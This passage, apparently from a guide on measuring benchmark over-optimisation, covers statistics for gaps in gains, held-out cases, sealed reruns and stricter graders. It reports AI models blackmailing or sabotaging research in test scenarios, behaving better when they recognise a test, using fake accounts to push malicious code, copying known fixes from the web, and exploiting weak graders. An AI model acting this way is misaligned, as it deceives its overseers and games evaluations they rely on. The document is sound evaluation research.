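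In October 2026, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo applied the idea to programming agents with MaxxBench. They changed the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs, and updated the tests and reference solutions to match. Some of the changes were small, such as requiring lowercase filenames, yet many agents' scores fell sharply.

According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's designers tried to prevent contamination by writing all 113 tasks from scratch and never contributing the solutions to the public projects on which the tasks are based. This protects against contamination in models trained before the benchmark's release, but developers of later models can obtain the tasks or train on similar ones.

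*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reported a repeat of the MaxxBench comparison, with the original and altered tasks run in the same software. Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% on the original tasks to 68.0% on the altered ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. Each model attempted each original task four times and each altered task twice. If we treat attempts as independent, which is only roughly right, each drop has a margin of error of about 8 points. Both models therefore probably did worse on the altered tasks, but the 2.5-point difference between their drops could easily be noise.

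The researchers suggest that the models may have overfitted to DeepSWE, but without results from an unexposed model, the lower scores could also be because the altered tasks are harder. An extra requirement gives a model another way to fail. Suppose Kimi could solve 83.8% of the altered tasks if the new requirement were ignored, and met that requirement in 85% of those. Even with no memorisation, its score would be about 71%, close to the 68% it got.

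A model capable of long programming jobs is unlikely to find lowercase filenames difficult. If it fails on them, it may be reproducing a familiar solution instead of working from the instructions. Changes to the starting code are harder to judge because they could add real work.

Evaluators could collect the missing evidence fairly easily by running both sets on a model trained before DeepSWE existed, preferably one strong enough to solve a good share of the tasks. If that model's score also fell by 13 points, the drops would be weak evidence of overfitting, whereas a fall of only 2 points would be strong evidence that the newer models had adapted to the originals. Experienced programmers could also attempt some tasks from each set, though hiring them would cost far more.

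Evaluators can learn more by looking at how a model fails. In a separate study of another benchmark, Terminal-Bench, Schaeffer and Räuker (2026) edited a task so that it contradicted a rule in the original hidden tests. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 still applied the old rule. Extra difficulty might explain a wrong answer, but it can't easily explain one that follows a rule the task contradicts. The best alterations therefore make the original solution recognisably wrong, so evaluators can count how often a model gives it.

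### Using cases dated after training

Exams, programming contests and software bugs provide a steady supply of new cases. A model can't have memorised a question written after its training ended. If its score falls on later questions, it may have seen the earlier ones. This is one explanation for the models that improved on the 2024 AIME exam but not on the 2025 one.

These cases are easy to collect, but nobody has matched their difficulty to the benchmark's. One year's exam may be harder than another's, and the bugs programmers report in a mature project may differ from those they reported when it was new. There may also be too few cases, as with AIME's 30 questions a year.

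The relevant date for held-out questions is the end of the tuned model's training, including the tuning. Suppose a base model's data ends in January, an exam takes place in March, and developers tune the model in June on material that includes the exam. Only the tuned model will have seen the questions, so its gain on them will be too large and may hide over-optimisation. A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test, whatever its training date.

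New questions can still be familiar in substance, because exam writers reuse ideas and programmers make the same mistakes in many projects. Such cases test whether a model has memorised particular answers, but a high score on them doesn't show that it can handle unfamiliar problems.

### Keeping the cases private

Private cases can stay unseen longer than public ones. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a benchmark built on code that the company licensed from other businesses. The tasks include billing, tax calculations and moving customers between systems, and agents have to work out each business's conventions. The code and solutions aren't on the public internet, so a model is much less likely to have trained on them.

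Real-SWE has only ten tasks. The company tested eight combinations of model and agent software and counted 640 attempts, or eight per task for each combination. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts. Repeated attempts reduce the noise on those ten tasks, but they are weak evidence of how the model would do on others. In the extreme case where a model either always solves a given task or never does, the success rate from ten tasks has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points in either direction.

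A lower score on a private benchmark than on a public one suggests over-optimisation, but the private tasks often differ in more than their secrecy. For example, working on a company's billing code requires knowledge that working on a public project may not. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to notice if a task is ambiguous or its tests reject good solutions. Evaluators can reduce these problems by writing one large set of tasks, publishing a random part and keeping the rest private, so that the two parts are about equally difficult from the start.

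### Changing the format or the grader

Evaluators can test whether a model's gain depends on the form of the questions by asking the same questions in another form. They might remove the lettered options, for instance, or have the model explain an answer to a customer. They need to mark the answers differently to test whether the gain depends on the grader's weaknesses. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the same panel of judges preferred the tuned model when judging with the rubric and the untuned model when judging without it.

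If a gain disappears when the format or grader changes, it was probably tied to the old one. Memorised answers may still help the model after a format change, because the facts being tested are the same. The new format may also cause failures, and the new grader may have its own biases. Evaluators should therefore test the tuned and untuned models under both the old and new conditions, and have people check a sample of the marks.

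For agents, evaluators also need to keep the surrounding software the same across both sets of cases. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compares the scores that companies published with several new models. On AutomationBench, Anthropic reported 26.9% for Claude Opus 5, while Meta reported 50.3% for the same model. The gap probably reflects differences in the software, the benchmark version, the budgets or the scoring. If an evaluator used Meta's figure as the benchmark score but ran the held-out cases under conditions like Anthropic's, they might mistake the effect of the different conditions for overfitting.

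A more careful grader can take a very long time to build. Cognition paid particular attention to whether a project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code, would accept a model's work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* says each task took over 40 hours of a maintainer's time, most of it presumably spent turning their judgment into written criteria. At that rate, 100 tasks would take two people about a year. Once the criteria are fixed, a model can also be tuned to satisfy them without satisfying the maintainers.

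### Asking people who use the model

The held-out cases that best measure true quality are the tasks people use the model for. A team can show users answers from the tuned and untuned models, unlabelled, and ask which helped them more. For programming, the team can count how many of each model's changes maintainers accept and how many they later have to undo.

If the benchmark score rises but users don't prefer the tuned model, the tuning may have been too narrow, or the benchmark may never have measured what those users need. These problems need different fixes, and a replica of the benchmark can help tell them apart. If the gain also appears on the replica, the model has probably learned something general that its users don't value. If it doesn't, the gain was probably specific to the original benchmark.

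Small improvements take many comparisons to detect. If users prefer the tuned model's answer 55% of the time, a team needs about 780 comparisons to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split at the usual 5% significance level. At ten minutes per comparison, that takes 130 hours. Experts cost more, and they may disagree.

People can also be wrong about which answer is better. If OpenAI had judged the sycophantic update to GPT-4o by the same kind of quick approval that shaped its training, the update would probably have looked like an improvement. People usually judge an answer more reliably after they have used it. For example, a customer whose program fails after a week will know that the confident description that came with it was false.

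### Testing behaviour

Some benchmarks measure how a model behaves, for instance whether it obeys its operators when nobody is checking. They put the model in situations where it could behave badly, while its true quality is how it behaves outside the test. Developers can't test every situation, so they have to hope that what they teach in some situations will carry over to others.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Teaching Claude Why* with three fictional scenarios in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Their untuned model, Claude Sonnet 4, was already a finished chatbot and misbehaved in 22% of runs on average. Its pretraining had ended before Anthropic published the scenarios, so it could not have learned them from the published text.

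The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 new scenarios that closely resembled the test. In every example, the AI declined a chance to misbehave. They then changed the process that generated the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its ethics and values. Finally, they tried material much less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice.

| Training material | Amount, in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
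|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

On the test alone, the last two models look equally good. The researchers also used an automated audit, which covers a wider range of behaviour, as a held-out measure. Training on scenarios like the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained to give advice did better in the audit and had the best overall misbehaviour score of the models compared. Its training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of test-like scenarios.

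Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour is often more effective than demonstrating the behaviour alone. The quality of the advice clearly mattered. When they left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%. But the better test-like scenarios also contained ethical reasoning, and training on them didn't carry over to the audit. The distance between the training material and the test may also have mattered. A model can learn a rule for recognisable temptations from many similar scenarios, and has less opportunity to learn one from advice on varied dilemmas.

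Material even less like the test also helped. The researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories in which AIs behaved well, and its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers say they don't know which features of the stories were responsible.

In this study, the same three scenarios were a target for one kind of training and held-out cases for another. They were not entirely separate from the advice training, because the researchers used the test results while improving their material. The audit is therefore the more important evidence, but the study used an older version of it, and Anthropic designed the training and both tests.

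Production models show a similar pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like the blackmail test, and its rate of blackmail fell almost to zero. But Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test. Anthropic also trained Haiku 4.5 on scenarios like the test, so its perfect score could reflect either a narrow improvement or a broad one.

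Evaluators can also vary the point at which a test begins. Britain's AI Security Institute found that none of the models in one study sabotaged safety research unprompted. It then placed them in situations where sabotage was already under way. Anthropic's Mythos Preview actively continued it in 7% of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. The original test alone would have given all four the same score.

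### When a model recognises a test

If a model recognises that it is being tested and behaves better because of it, held-out behavioural cases will give the same misleading result as the old ones. Maths problems mostly don't have this weakness.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it doesn't recognise as tests and in none of those it does. The untuned version recognises 30% of tests, so it misbehaves in 14% of them. Tuning raises the recognition rate to 90% and changes nothing else, so the tuned model misbehaves in 2% of tests, a gain of 12 points. If it recognises the held-out cases equally often, it gains 12 points on those too. The gap between the two gains is then zero, even though the model's behaviour with real users hasn't improved.

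Recent models often consider the possibility of a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a decline in several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). The model may then have decided that the situation was real, or acted as it would have done anyway, so the figure doesn't measure how often its behaviour changed.

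Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring an effect on behaviour. A judging model examined evidence from inside Mythos 5.2 and scored how far awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that 43% of the transcripts reached the level at which the evidence connected the awareness to the choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount a good result.

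One way to estimate the effect is to tell the model it is being tested and see what changes. peralice (2026) did this in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using a task that gave the model an opportunity to cheat. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line had little effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

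peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a set of tasks built to tempt models into cheating. It cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But on an ordinary programming task whose grader happened to have flaws, Fable 5.2 exploited them. This is the pattern we would expect if the model behaves better mainly when a temptation looks like a deliberate test. The evidence is thin, since it comes from a few days' work and the ordinary task was a single example, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

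Similar doubts have arisen about training meant to make models more honest. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason about written rules before it acts. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025), a review of recent papers, reports that it greatly reduced covert misbehaviour, but that some of the improvement came from the models knowing they were being tested. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agree that newer models behaved better in later tests, but disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models knew they were being tested.

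It is better to keep the situation the same and change only the clues that it is a test, as peralice did, than to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. Those two groups of runs can differ in more than awareness, because the most tempting situations may also be the most artificial. Evaluators should also measure test recognition separately for the tuned and untuned models, since a rise in recognition could account for part of the gain. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) include a measurement of recognition in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*. They placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and examined both how readily and how well the models could distinguish tests from real use.

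Evaluators can also make the tests more realistic. AISI used Petri, an open-source program for testing behaviour, to build a tool that imitates the conditions in which companies deploy models. The tool can remove obvious clues that the model is being tested, but a sufficiently capable model may find others. Evaluators can avoid artificial scenarios by using records of real conversations, provided that users consent and evaluators protect their privacy. But serious misbehaviour may be so rare that finding any would require a very large number of conversations. If it occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 will contain no examples about 90% of the time.

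## Calculating the gap in gains and finding its cause

With a fair baseline and suitable held-out cases, evaluators need the tuned and untuned models' scores on both the benchmark and the held-out cases, four scores in all, to calculate how much of a gain carried over. In this invented example, each model attempts 500 benchmark cases and 500 held-out cases.

| | Benchmark | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
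| Untuned model | 60% | 55% |
| Tuned model | 78% | 58% |
| Gain | 18 points | 3 points |

The gap in gains is 18 − 3 = 15 points. The untuned model scored 5 points lower on the held-out cases than on the benchmark, probably because the held-out cases are harder, so the tuned model's 20-point drop overstates the problem by 5 points.

The subtraction is valid only if the extra difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. That is plausible when all the scores are near the middle of the scale, but much less so when one is near 0% or 100%.

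### Error bars

A different 500 cases would have given slightly different scores. Because both models attempted the same cases, evaluators can estimate this uncertainty by comparing the models case by case. Suppose that on the benchmark the tuned model solved 24% of cases that the untuned model failed, and failed 6% that the untuned model solved. On the held-out cases, the figures were 15% and 12%.

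The gain is g − l, where g is the share of cases gained and l is the share lost. Its standard error, the typical size of the error that comes from having only n cases, is √[(g + l − (g − l)²)/n]. For the benchmark this is √[(0.30 − 0.0324)/500] = 0.023, or 2.3 points, and for the held-out cases it is almost the same. The two sets contain different cases, so their errors are independent, and the standard error of the gap is √(2.3² + 2.3²), or about 3.3 points.

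| | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark gain | 18 | 2.3 | 13.5 to 22.5 |
| Held-out gain | 3 | 2.3 | −1.5 to 7.5 |
| Gap in gains | 15 | 3.3 | 8.6 to 21.4 |

Evaluators with only the four percentages, and not the results for each case, would have to treat the two models' scores as independent, which would make the standard error of the gap 4.2 points.

The interval for the gap is well above zero, so the tuning helped much more on the benchmark than elsewhere. The data also support the stronger claim that most of the gain did not carry over. The held-out gain is 6 points short of half the benchmark gain, which would be 9 points, with a 95% interval for the shortfall of roughly 1 to 11 points. But these results don't show that quality fell. The held-out score rose slightly, and the true change could be anything from a small loss to a gain of more than 7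 points.

The gap between two gains can be due to chance even if one gain is statistically significant and the other isn't. With the same standard errors, a benchmark gain of 6 points would be significant and a held-out gain of 3 would not, but the 3-point gap between them could easily be due to chance.

### How many cases to use

With 500 held-out cases, the evaluators have only about a 25% chance of detecting a true gain of 3 points at the usual 5% significance level. For an 80% chance, they need n = 7.85 × (g + l − (g − l)²)/(g − l)² cases, which is about 2,350 with the shares above. The factor 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With 500 cases, the smallest gain they would detect 80% of the time is about 6.5 points.

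Evaluators should do this calculation before the test, because a result of "no significant change" means little without it. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) makes the same point about contamination audits, where a valid p-value supports a positive finding but does not show how much exposure the audit could have missed.

Running each case several times can be cheaper than writing new ones. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) tested the same Llama 2 model twice on school maths problems, and its right-or-wrong results differed on about 19% of them. When each problem's results were averaged over 50 attempts, two such averages typically differed by only 0.04. If both models in the example varied as much between runs, about 19% of the held-out results would change without any tuning, compared with the 27% that did change. Averaging many attempts would then reduce the standard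 error of the held-out gain from 2.3 points to about 1.3, and roughly 690 cases attempted many times would be as informative as 2,350 attempted once. The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of cases, so more attempts can't reduce it.

Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* compared methods for correcting model scores for contamination. One method, LNE-Blocking, overcorrected about twice as much as another, RailCap (0.084 against 0.042). Yet its average error looked almost four times smaller, because pushing scores too low on some questions offset the remaining effect of contamination on others.

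A held-out gain of 3 points could combine a large improvement on easy cases with a loss on hard ones. Evaluators can check by splitting the cases according to how often the untuned model solves them. They should base the split on different runs from the ones used to measure the gain. Otherwise the "hard" group will include cases that the untuned model failed through bad luck, and these will seem to improve even if the tuning had no effect.

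### Related cases and scores near the ceiling

The standard errors above are too small if the cases come in related groups. Suppose the 500 held-out cases are bugs from 50 codebases, ten from each, and the changes in a model's results on bugs from the same codebase have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the held-out gain is then 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8 times as large, so its standard error rises from 2.3 points to 3.9. The 500 cases give about as much precision as 180 unrelated ones. Evaluators can allow for this by resampling whole codebases instead of single bugs when they calculate the interval. This matters for SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from a collection built on only 12 projects.

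The gap can also mislead when scores are near 100%. Suppose tuning raises a model from 90% to 95% on the benchmark and from 60% to 80% on the held-out cases. The gap is −15 points, which suggests that tuning helped more on the new cases, yet it halved the number of errors on both sets. Both calculations are correct, and their disagreement is a sign that the benchmark has too little room left to measure improvement. In the main example, tuning removed 45% of the errors on the benchmark and only 7% on the held-out cases, so it helped more on the benchmark whether the gain is measured in points or in errors removed.

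### Using several held-out sets

Held-out sets that differ from the benchmark to varying degrees can show how narrow a gain is. If the model in the example gained 15 points on reworded benchmark questions but only 3 on newly written ones, it would have learned those particular problems, not just their wording. If it gained 15 points on new questions in the same format but only 3 when the format changed, it would more likely have learned the format.

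Each additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. *MathConstruct* (2025) introduced a benchmark of olympiad-style maths problems and compared 12 models on the original and rephrased versions. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 4.0 points higher on the original, with a margin of error of 3.6. That gap is significant for a single test, but it was not significant after a correction for 12 tests. If none of 12 models has a real gap, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to have one, there is a 46% chance that at least one will appear to. The simplest protection is to name one main held-out set before running anything and treat the other sets as clues to the cause.

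### What different results suggest

The table assumes that both models had a fair test and that the held-out cases measure the same ability as the benchmark.

| Benchmark gain | Held-out gain | What this supports | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | About as large | The tuning taught something that works on new cases, or both sets share a flaw | Change the format and the grader, and ask users |
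| Large | Smaller, but clearly above zero | Part of the gain is specific to the benchmark | Look for the cause, and test earlier checkpoints |
| Large | Near zero, with a narrow interval | Nearly all of the gain is specific to the benchmark | Look for the cause |
| Large | Near zero, with a wide interval | Some of the gain is specific to the benchmark, but quality may have risen or fallen slightly | Add held-out cases or attempts |
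| Large | Clearly below zero | The model got worse at what the held-out cases measure | Return to an earlier checkpoint, and test other skills |
| Small, from a high starting score | Larger | The benchmark may be too easy to show the improvement | Use a harder benchmark |
| Near zero | Near zero | The tuning had no effect that this test could detect | Check how small an effect it could have detected |

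The table includes a recommendation to test earlier checkpoints even when the tuned model is clearly better than the untuned one, because comparing the two reveals over-optimisation only at a late stage.

### When no untuned model is available

Outsiders often have only the tuned model's two scores (78% and 58% in the example) and cannot directly tell how much harder the held-out cases are. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) estimates this from other models. Evaluators run a group of reference models on both the benchmark and the held-out cases, then fit a smooth curve relating the two scores. The curve gives the benchmark score expected of a model with the tuned model's held-out score, and evaluators subtract this from the tuned model's actual benchmark score.

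In an example from Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the held-out set. Its expected benchmark score, based on the reference models, is 37%, but it scores 72%, an excess of 35 points. In the running example, if reference models that score 58% on the held-out cases typically score 63% on the benchmark, the tuned model's excess is 15 points.

To fit the curve, they pair the models' scores on the two sets by rank, lowest with lowest and so on upwards. They include an imaginary model that guesses at random, which sets the bottom of the curve. They then repeat the calculation many times, resampling both the cases and the reference models, so the interval reflects uncertainty about both.

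Unlike the gap in gains, the excess includes anything the tuned model inherited from its base model. Dekoninck and colleagues use "contamination" more broadly than most researchers, for any benchmark score that is too high by this test, whatever the reason. A model can therefore count as contaminated even if its team never trained on the benchmark and only picked the version that scored best on it.

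The ConStat paper tested its method on 61 models deliberately trained on benchmark questions or rephrased versions of them. ConStat detected 98% of these when the held-out set contained new questions. Of the 46 models trained on the original wording, it detected 89% when the held-out set contained rephrased questions. The best earlier method detected 71% and 85%, respectively, and needed uncontaminated test cases that an outside evaluator wouldn't have. ConStat's estimates of the size of the effect were also close to the true values, except for three models that had reached the maximum score on the questions they had trained on.

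Mistral-7B scored 39% on GSM8K, about 8 points more than its performance on newly generated problems would predict. The three best 7-billion-parameter models on a popular leaderboard exceeded their predicted scores on the same test by about 7 points. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that selection may explain the higher scores of these three models, since thousands of models competed on that leaderboard and developers often chose settings by their benchmark scores.

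A large excess can also have a cause other than over-optimisation. Microsoft's Phi-2 scored 39 points higher on GSM8K than expected from its score on MathQA, a different maths benchmark. The model could write out its reasoning on GSM8K but had to pick an option immediately on MathQA. Dekoninck and colleagues think this put small models trained to reason at a disadvantage. Such differences matter more when the held-out set is less similar to the benchmark.

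The main weakness is that the reference models may be contaminated too, in which case ConStat measures only how much more contaminated the tested model is than they are. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the others and removed one that looked contaminated, but this can't detect contamination that all the reference models share. ConStat is also less reliable when the tested model is much stronger than every reference model, because the curve has no data in that range.

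Evaluators who can get a clean untuned model should still use it. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) summarises a reanalysis of the ConStat data by Xiao and Cheng, who compared 74 models tuned from Llama-2-7B with a clean base model. They calculated the gap in gains by subtracting each tuned model's accuracy on paraphrases from its accuracy on the original questions, then subtracting the same difference for the base model. The gap was 18.7 points for models trained on the test set and −1.2 for models trained only on the benchmark's legitimate training questions. The comparison with the base model was essential because, on one of the four benchmarks, clean base models scored about 21 points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, although they had trained on neither.

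#### Replacing the reference models with private questions

For CleanScore, Opoku and Banahene write two new versions of each benchmark question, with the same numbers and the same answer, and measure how much better the model does on the original. They then do the same with questions that have never been public, to measure how much rewording alone changes the score. The difference between the two results estimates the advantage from having seen the original, without needing an untuned model or reference models. Rewording may not affect scores on the private questions exactly as it does on the public ones, so Opoku and Banahene widen the interval by an amount chosen in advance.

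Audits of five open models on GSM8K and ARC, a science benchmark, used 200 questions from each benchmark and found no clear advantage in any of the ten cases. This is weak evidence that the models were clean, because the rule for declaring an advantage would have detected a planted ten-point advantage in only 5% to 11% of audits.

Opoku and Banahene also found a more basic limitation of any held-out set made by rewording. They deliberately trained four models on some of the benchmark questions. Accuracy rose by 25 points on the wording used in training and by 19 points on new paraphrases, so comparing the two would reveal only 6 of the 25 points. They estimated that the comparison would miss about 76% of the effect, with an interval from 50% to 113%. Reworded questions are therefore useful for detecting memorised wording, but can't reliably show that a model wasn't trained on the questions.

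### Looking for the cause

A gap of 15 points doesn't show what caused it, or even how many benchmark cases leaked, if any did. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* points out that the effect on the score also depends on how the model was exposed to the leaked cases and how much room it had to improve. If training on a case guarantees a correct answer, leaks in 37.5% of the benchmark would be enough to add 15 points to a score of 60%. If training on a case raises accuracy on it by only 25 points, as in Opoku and Banahene's experiment, 60% of the benchmark would have to have leaked to produce the same gain.

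Evaluators can start with the 120 benchmark cases that the tuned model solved and the untuned model didn't. They can read what the tuned model did in these cases and compare it with the 75 held-out cases that it newly solved. Anything that helped only on the benchmark should be much more common among the 120.

#### Recalled test rules

A model that has memorised hidden tests may mention requirements that nobody gave it. Schaeffer and Räuker looked for this in November 2026 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules from the hidden tests, as if they were part of its instructions, in 23.3% of its attempts, while Kimi K3 never did.

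The comparison is informative because the two models are closely related. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) adds that it has the same base and received much more reinforcement learning. K3 is therefore close to an untuned version of K3.1 Pro, and the recall probably came from the later training.

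*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes a replication in which an automated judge checked what the models wrote for rules that appeared neither in the task nor in anything they had read while working on it. The researchers then tried asking the models directly to list their instructions, after writing the start of their reasoning for them.

| | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| While solving the task | 9 of 63 tasks (14.3%) | 1 of 63 tasks (1.6%) |
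| When listing its instructions | 34 of 66 tasks (51.5%) | 6 of 66 tasks (9.1%) |

If the tasks were independent and the two models were equally likely to state hidden rules while working, a difference as large as 9 against 1 would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. Kimi K3's results roughly show how many rules a model can guess or the judge can misidentify. K3.1 Pro is stronger and may guess better, but guessing can't easily explain why it kept following the old rule in the task that Schaeffer and Räuker edited.

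In one task, on measuring radioactivity in food, K3.1 Pro considered an additional correction that seemed physically justified. It decided against the correction because of a prohibition that it wrongly attributed to its instructions. The answer it submitted was within the range that the hidden test accepts.

These percentages count tasks in which recall occurred, not points added to the score. K3.1 Pro might have solved some of the nine tasks without the hidden rule, and may have failed others despite recalling it. To estimate the effect on the score, evaluators could change the hidden rules in a random half of the tasks and update the instructions to match. They could then measure how much more the tuned model's score falls on the changed half than the untuned model's does.

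#### Looked-up answers

An agent with internet access may find an answer it never memorised. Many programming benchmarks use bugs that people fixed years ago, so the fixes are public. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how the coding company Cursor measured this on SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench Verified.

Cursor had a model inspect 731 attempts by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 57% of them, the agent found the fix on the web and reproduced it almost exactly. In 9%, it searched the project's saved history for the later change that fixed the bug. The agent retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

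Cursor then reran the benchmark in a sealed environment. Before the agent started, the test software deleted the project's history and replaced it with a single snapshot. It also blocked internet access except to a list of sites that supply standard software packages.

| Model | Ordinary test | Sealed test | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.1 | 73.0 | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 74.7 | 54.0 | 20.7 |
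| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | under 1 |

If sealing the environment had made the tasks much harder even for an agent that wasn't looking up the answers, for example by cutting it off from documentation, Opus 4.6 should have lost more than a point. The larger drops in other models are probably due to lost access to the answers. The largest drop was for Cursor's own model, Composer, and the second-largest was for a competitor's, so commercial interest doesn't explain the result, although Cursor does have its own private benchmark to promote.

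Attempts in which Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix accounted for about 55 points of its score, but the score fell by only 14 points when it couldn't retrieve fixes. It must have been able to solve roughly three quarters of those tasks another way, by working out a fix or remembering one. Counting how often a model cheats can therefore greatly overstate the effect on its score, which a sealed rerun measures better. How often a model cheats also depends on its instructions. Jain notes that attempts to cheat became more common when Cursor told the agent to keep working without stopping.

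To measure how much of a benchmark gain comes from looking up answers, evaluators need to seal the environment for both the tuned and untuned models. If the 18-point gain in the example shrank to 10, looking up answers would account for 8 points of it. Some evaluators already seal their tests routinely. Epoch AI reports in *SWE-bench Verified*, its account of how it runs that benchmark, that it blocks the network and removes any project history later than the bug report.

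#### Weak graders

A model can also raise its score by writing wrong answers that pass the tests. Evaluators can check for this by writing stricter tests and marking the same answers again, without running the models again. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, did this for SWE-bench Verified.

They first found code that was related to each bug but that the original tests never ran, and had a language model write tests for it. They then had a model write incorrect patches that passed every existing test, and wrote further tests to catch those. In one Django task, a correct patch has to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original tests used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches passed without the conversion.

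The 30 highest-ranked agents produced 11,041 patches that passed the original tests. The stricter tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The agents' scores fell by 14.56 points on average. The leader's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues examined 100 rejected patches and found that 46% had faulty logic and 29% fixed only part of the problem.

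Some of the rejections may be mistakes, because language models wrote the new tests and a correct patch can differ from the official one. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by producing correct alternative patches and loosening any test that rejected them. Three models voted on which alternatives were correct, so the safeguard also depends on language models.

Evaluators can look for over-optimisation by checking whether the tuned model loses more than the untuned one under stricter tests. A drop alone is not evidence of it. All of the top five agents lost at least 12 points, which mostly shows that the original tests were weak. Suppose the untuned model in the example falls from 60% to 52% under stricter tests, and the tuned model from 78% to 62%. The gain then shrinks from 18 points to 10, so 8 points of the original gain came from answers that only the weaker tests accepted.

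Evaluators should also strengthen the tests for the held-out cases, because a weakness shared by both sets inflates both gains and keeps the gap small. Using harder tasks does not solve this problem. When Yu and colleagues applied their method to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, scores fell by an average of 16.46 points, slightly more than on the easier benchmark.

#### Lost skills

The held-out cases test the same ability as the benchmark, so they don't show whether tuning damaged other abilities. A model tuned on programming may have become worse at following instructions, writing in French or expressing uncertainty. Evaluators have to compare the tuned and untuned models on unrelated tasks that cover the tuned model's other uses.

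A loss of a few points is as hard to detect as a gain of the same size. A team that tests ten skills with 500 cases each will probably miss a 3-point loss in any one of them, but it can pool the ten results to detect a general decline. If it looks at the skills separately, it needs to correct for making ten comparisons, and it should retest a skill on new cases before concluding that the skill has declined.

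Some losses are deliberate. Maier reports that Moonshot measured Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write programs that exploit security flaws and intentionally reduced it before release. A comparison with K3 on such tasks should show a drop, but that would mean the tuning had worked. Evaluators therefore need to know what the developers were trying to change.

#### Adding up the causes

The effects of different causes overlap, so evaluators can't add them together. A fix that an agent copies from the web is usually correct and will pass stricter tests. Once evaluators seal the environment, the agent may instead write its own patch, which stricter tests may reject. Evaluators should therefore make the corrections one after another and recalculate both gains each time.

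| Conditions | Benchmark gain | Held-out gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 18 | 3 | 15 |
| Sealed environment | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Sealed environment and stricter tests | 7 | 2 | 5 |

In this continuation of the example, looking up answers explains about half of the gap and weak tests explain a little more. The remaining 5 points could be due to recall, to selecting the version that happened to suit the benchmark, or to chance, since the standard error is about 3.3 points. Making the corrections in the opposite order might have changed the amounts assigned to the two causes, but the final row would be the same.

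### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

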